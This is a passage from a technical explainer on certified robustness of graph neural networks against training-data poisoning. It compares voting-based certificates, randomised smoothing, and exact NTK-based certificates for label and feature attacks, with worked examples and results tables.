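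If 60 models vote and a prediction wins by 45 votes to 10, the gap of 35 means the prediction can withstand 17 changed votes. Under the edge-centred version, it tolerates 17 edge changes, so a single fake paper with 18 citations exceeds the limit. Under the node-centred version, it tolerates 17 fake papers with any number of citations, but only eight changes to existing edges.

With 50 parts, PGNNCert can certify predictions against at most 25 changes. Splitting the graph reduced accuracy slightly, from 73% for an ordinary GCN to 68% on Cora-ML, and from 86% to 83% or 85% on PubMed, depending on the version of PGNNCert.

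Gosch and colleagues object that this accuracy is no better than what a network that ignores the edges could achieve. They ran Li and colleagues' code with 60 parts on the same data splits, and the node-centred version had lower certified accuracy against edge changes than that network on every graph they tested. They also reject the claim that PGNNCert covers altered features in node classification. Every part contains every node, so changing the features of one labelled node can affect all the models.

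The PubMed result suggests that the baseline, a network without edges, should be more accurate there. PGNNCert's models each receive only about 0.09 neighbours per node on PubMed and must rely almost entirely on the papers' words, yet their vote was 83% to 85% accurate. A good network without edges can probably do about as well, far above the 73.09% that Gosch and colleagues report for theirs. If so, ST-GPA's edge certificate must beat a higher baseline on PubMed than the paper's comparison implies.

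Randomised smoothing is another way to certify predictions. The defender trains on many random versions of the data and outputs the most common prediction. Suppose each random version leaves out each node with a probability of 0.9. If an attacker adds three fake nodes, 73% of the versions contain none of them, so the attack doesn't affect the predictions in those versions. If the most common class is predicted in 80% of versions of the clean graph and the runner-up in 15%, then under attack the first is still predicted in at least 58% and the runner-up in at most 38%. The final prediction therefore can't change, however many links the fake nodes have.

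Lai and colleagues developed a smoothing certificate against injected nodes in 2024. Gosch and colleagues' earlier paper on provable robustness describes it as the only previous certificate for poisoned GNNs. The certificate's guarantee is probabilistic because the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of random versions. Li and colleagues used 1,000 random versions in their comparison, where each fake node had five links. The node-centred version of PGNNCert beat both variants of Lai and colleagues' method, while the edge-centred version beat only one. The comparison did not include a network without edges.

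### Writing training as equations

Voting-based certificates apply to ensembles, so they can't be used to determine how robust an ordinary GCN is. That requires solving the attacker's bilevel problem, or at least finding a reliable bound on its solution. This is possible for extremely wide networks because their training has a simple mathematical description.

The description uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of numbers with one entry for each pair of nodes:

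Q_ij = E[ ⟨∇_θ f_i, ∇_θ f_j⟩ ]

Here f_i is the network's output for node i, and the average is over random starting weights. The entry Q_ij measures how much a small training step on node j moves the output for node i. In a network of infinite width, these values stay fixed throughout training. If the network trains with the soft-margin loss, which penalises outputs that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, the result is the same as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. With classes +1 and −1, the output for a target t is

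p_t = Σ_i y_i α_i Q_ti

where the sum covers the labelled nodes and the sign of p_t gives the predicted class. Training sets the weights α_i, which lie between 0 and a cap C.

Suppose three labelled nodes all have the label +1, their kernel values with the target are 3, 3 and 1, and every weight is at the cap C. The output is 7C. Flipping the label of one node with the value 3 reduces the output to C, which is still positive. Flipping both reduces it to −5C. No single flip can therefore change the prediction, but two flips can.

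In general, training on the false labels also changes the victim's weights. But finding the weights is a convex problem, and weights solve it exactly when they satisfy a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The defender can replace the training run in the attacker's problem with these conditions, which leaves a single optimisation.

That optimisation still contains products of unknowns, such as a label ỹ_i times its weight α_i. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) replaces each such product with a new variable z_i and adds linear constraints that force z_i to equal α_i when the label is +1 and −α_i when it is −1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which good solvers exist. Each labelled node has three yes-or-no variables, one for its label after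 the attack and two for whether its weight is at zero or at the cap.

The solver looks for the flips that push the target's output furthest towards the other class. If the output still keeps its sign, the prediction is safe. This certificate is exact because no step is an approximation, so when it fails, some set of flips within the budget changes the infinitely wide network's prediction.

QPCert, which Gosch and colleagues had developed earlier in 2024, uses the same approach for altered features. The labels stay fixed and the attacker changes the kernel. QPCert computes a lower and an upper limit for every kernel value and lets each value vary freely between them. Suppose all the weights stay at the cap in the example with values of 3, 3 and 1. If the attacker can lower each value by up to 2, the output is still at least C, and QPCert certifies the prediction. If the attacker can lower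 each by up to 2.5, the output's lower limit is −0.5C, and QPCert can't certify the prediction. However, there may be no real change to the features that lowers all three values by that much at once. QPCert's certificates therefore hold, but it can underestimate robustness. When Gosch and colleagues compared it with a real attack, the gap was small at small budgets and wider at larger ones.

### Differences between architectures

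Sabanayagam and colleagues used the exact certificate to compare GNNs on a version of Cora-ML with two classes and 20 labels. Against a single label flip (a 5% budget), certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a network without edges. No model had any predictions certified against four flips.

The network that is unbeatable under edge attacks was by far the weakest under label flips. Using the edges helps against label flips, perhaps because the graph connects each test node to more labelled nodes.

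These figures treat each test node separately, as if the attacker could choose a different flip for each one. A real attacker has to use the same poisoned labels for all of them. Suppose one flip would change the prediction for node A and a different flip would change it for node B, but no single flip would change both. Neither node has a certificate against one flip, but an attacker limited to one flip can change only one of the two predictions. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also computed a collective certificate, which gives the largest number of predictions that one set of flips can change.

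The table shows the share of 50 test nodes whose predictions, right or wrong, stay the same under the worst set of flips. SGC is a GCN without the ReLU step, and GCN Skip-PC is a GCN with extra connections that bypass some layers.

| Model | Cora-ML, 5% | Cora-ML, 10% | Cora-ML, 15% | CiteSeer, 5% | CiteSeer, 10% | CiteSeer, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 65.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
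| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% | 69.2% | 50.4% | 41.2% |
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 45.6% | 69.6% | 50.8% | 39.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 75.2% | 55.2% | 44.0% |
| GCN Skip-PC | 84.4% | 58.0% | 49.2% | 81.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| Network without edges | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 65.2% | 43.2% | 41.2% |

The best model depends on the graph. GCN Skip-PC was clearly ahead on CiteSeer at the smallest budget but slightly behind the GCN on Cora-ML. Most other differences between GNNs were small compared with the variation across random splits, which was often 5 to 10 points.

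On Cora-ML, the collective results stopped falling at around 40% to 50%. For SGC and APPNP, raising the budget from 20% to 25% of the labels changed less than an additional 1% of predictions. Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain this plateau. One possibility is that a few label flips can push nearly every prediction into the same class, which changes only the predictions that were in the other class. To change the rest, the attacker would have to reverse the two classes, which would take many more flips.

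The QPCert test most relevant to altered features is the one where the attacker controls only unlabelled nodes, because it depends on the victim training on the test data. A network that doesn't use the edges is immune in this test too. But when the attacker could change 10% of the unlabelled nodes on the two-class Cora-ML graph, nearly all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than this network at small and medium budgets. The QPCert results, unlike those for the edge certificates, are therefore a fairly clear reason to keep using the graph.

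GraphSAGE and GIN, which summed neighbours' features in these tests instead of averaging them, had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs. SGC often had the highest, but Gosch and colleagues caution that this may be because QPCert is more precise for SGC. Adding more edges to synthetic graphs raised a GCN's certified accuracy when the feature changes were small and lowered it when they were large. With more edges, a node's other neighbours can offset a small change, but a large change also affects more nodes.

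### The limits of the exact method

The time needed to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. Twenty labels mean 60 variables, and the 843 labels that ST-GPA used on Cora-ML would mean 2,529. In the ST-GPA paper, Gosch and colleagues put the method's limit at 100 to 200 training labels in one passage and at 20 to 40 in another about two-class tasks. The number of unlabelled nodes affects solving time much less, so the method suits graphs with very few labels. Gosch and colleagues also report that Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the label certificate to image datasets in 2026, with some loss of accuracy.

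The results also assume networks of infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference from the infinite-width output shrinks in proportion to ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The difference shrinks slowly, since ln(w)/√w is 0.74 for 8 units, 0.22 for 1,000 and 0.014 for a million. The GCNs in the ST-GPA experiments had 8 hidden units, and for networks that small, the exact method is at best a guide to which designs are more robust.

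### What each certificate assumes

| Certificate | What the attacker may change | What the defender must trust |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | Any training samples, up to a maximum number | Nothing else in the training data |
| SS-DPA | Labels | All the samples |
| ST-GPA, labels | Labels | Nodes, features and edges |
| ST-GPA, edges | Edges | Nodes, features and labels |
| ST-GPA, both | Labels and edges | Nodes and features |
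| PGNNCert | Edges and unlabelled nodes | Labels and the features of labelled nodes |
| Smoothing (Lai and colleagues) | Injected nodes | The original graph |
| QPCert | Features of untrusted nodes, each by a limited distance | Labels, edges and the features of verified nodes |
| Exact label certificate | Labels | Nodes, features and edges |

The entry for PGNNCert takes account of Gosch and colleagues' objection about altered features.

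The guarantees of all these methods except smoothing hold even if the attacker knows everything about the data and the defence. For example, the hash function doesn't need to be secret, because the proof assumes that every change lands in the part where it does the most harm.

A defender can use a voting certificate without a clean copy of the data. If the vote on the archive's current data tolerates 15 changes, and an attacker has already made no more than 15, the prediction is the same as it would have been on the clean data. This is an advantage over defences such as GPR-GAE, which have to learn from a clean graph. However, the defender has to guess how many changes the attacker made, and the certificate doesn't show that the prediction on the clean data was correct.

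The largest gap is fake nodes. Publishing a fake paper is probably the easiest way to attack the archive, but ST-GPA assumes the set of nodes and their features are fixed. A fake paper would appear in every part and could affect every vote. Only PGNNCert and the smoothing certificate cover this attack, and a defender who ignores the citations gets the same protection without either.
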